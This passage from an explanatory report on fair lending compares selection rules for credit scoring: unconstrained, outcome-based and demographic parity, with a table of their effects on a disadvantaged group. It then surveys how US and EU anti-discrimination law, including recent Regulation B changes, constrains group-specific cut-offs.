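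To see how much depends on the accuracy of the model, we can add outcome-based selection to the earlier comparison of mistaken scores. The table shows the change in A's mean:

| Where A's members really belong | Unconstrained (20% selected) | Outcome-based (30%) | Parity, A is 18% of applicants (50%) | Parity, A is 10% of applicants (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One band higher than recorded | +12.8 | +16.9 | +20.6 | +16.9 |
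| As recorded | +10.5 | +12.4 | +9.4 | −5.6 |
| One band lower than recorded | +6.0 | +4.5 | −7.5 | −22.5 |

Outcome-based selection is at most 4 points worse than the best rule in any row. Parity does better only if the scores underestimate A and the group is large enough to keep the common rate moderate. For the smaller group, parity only matches outcome-based selection in the top row and does much worse in the other two. An imperfect outcome model is therefore a poor reason to prefer parity for a small group, unless there is good evidence that the scores are too low.

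Parity is easier to defend when it passes the ceiling test described earlier, even on a pessimistic outcome curve. It then cannot harm the group, and its simplicity is an advantage.

When the test fails, a regulator could still keep most of the benefit of auditing. It would estimate the outcome curve once, use it to set a target for selection rates and check only the target. In the running example, the best rates are 30% for A and 75% for B, so the target ratio would be 40%. The bank should have to reach this by lending more to A, not less to B. The regulator would need to update the ratio when the applicants or the loan terms changed. It could also ask the bank to approve a few marginal applicants at random, as the South African lender did, and follow their scores and finances.

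### What the law allows

US commercial lenders can't lawfully apply most of these rules to racial groups or to men and women. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars them from discriminating by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, allows a credit scoring system to use age in some circumstances but no other protected characteristic. Under this reading, a lower cut-off for one racial group would be open discrimination, whether its purpose was demographic parity, equal opportunity or outcome-based selection. Separate repayment curves for each race would also be open discrimination, even if they made the scores more accurate.

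Lenders used to have a possible way round this. The Act permits special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise not get credit, and lenders could require participants to share a characteristic such as race. Since July 2026, Regulation B has barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. To use another protected characteristic, the lender must have evidence that each participant would have been refused credit because of it.

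Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB cited the order when it removed this liability from Regulation B. It argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination, and that liability for effects might lead lenders to consider race in setting policy. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, the CFPB expected lower costs for lenders but accepted that some consumers might face greater barriers to credit. It said it lacked the data to quantify the savings.

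The change may not last, because fair housing groups and two firms sued in May 2026 to overturn it. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that written arguments will continue until January 2027 and that the losing side will probably appeal.

Mortgages are a partial exception. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an executive order cannot overturn that. HUD, the federal housing department, proposed in January 2026 to remove its regulations on such claims, but the court's ruling would still stand. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the CFPB's change does not affect state laws that recognise disparate impact. A mortgage lender may therefore still have to justify a cut-off that excludes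 many more people in one group, but this does not permit it to set a separate cut-off for that group.

The single lower cut-off is the easiest of the alternatives to reconcile with these rules, because the lender doesn't need to know anyone's group to apply it. The new commentary prohibits neutral criteria only when they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender intends them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A cut-off based on the chance of repayment seems unlikely to be prohibited, particularly if the lender adopts it because the loans benefit borrowers in general. Lenders may still use information on group membership to test their own compliance, so an assessor inside a bank might be able to lawfully check the results for group A.

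European Union law gives more weight to unequal effects. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 and a 2004 directive on sex equality both cover services offered to the public, including credit. They prohibit indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A bank could try to justify a cut-off by its need to avoid losses. Separate cut-offs would normally be direct discrimination, but both directives let member states adopt specific measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to race or sex. National law would therefore determine whether a bank could use separate cut-offs to help group A.
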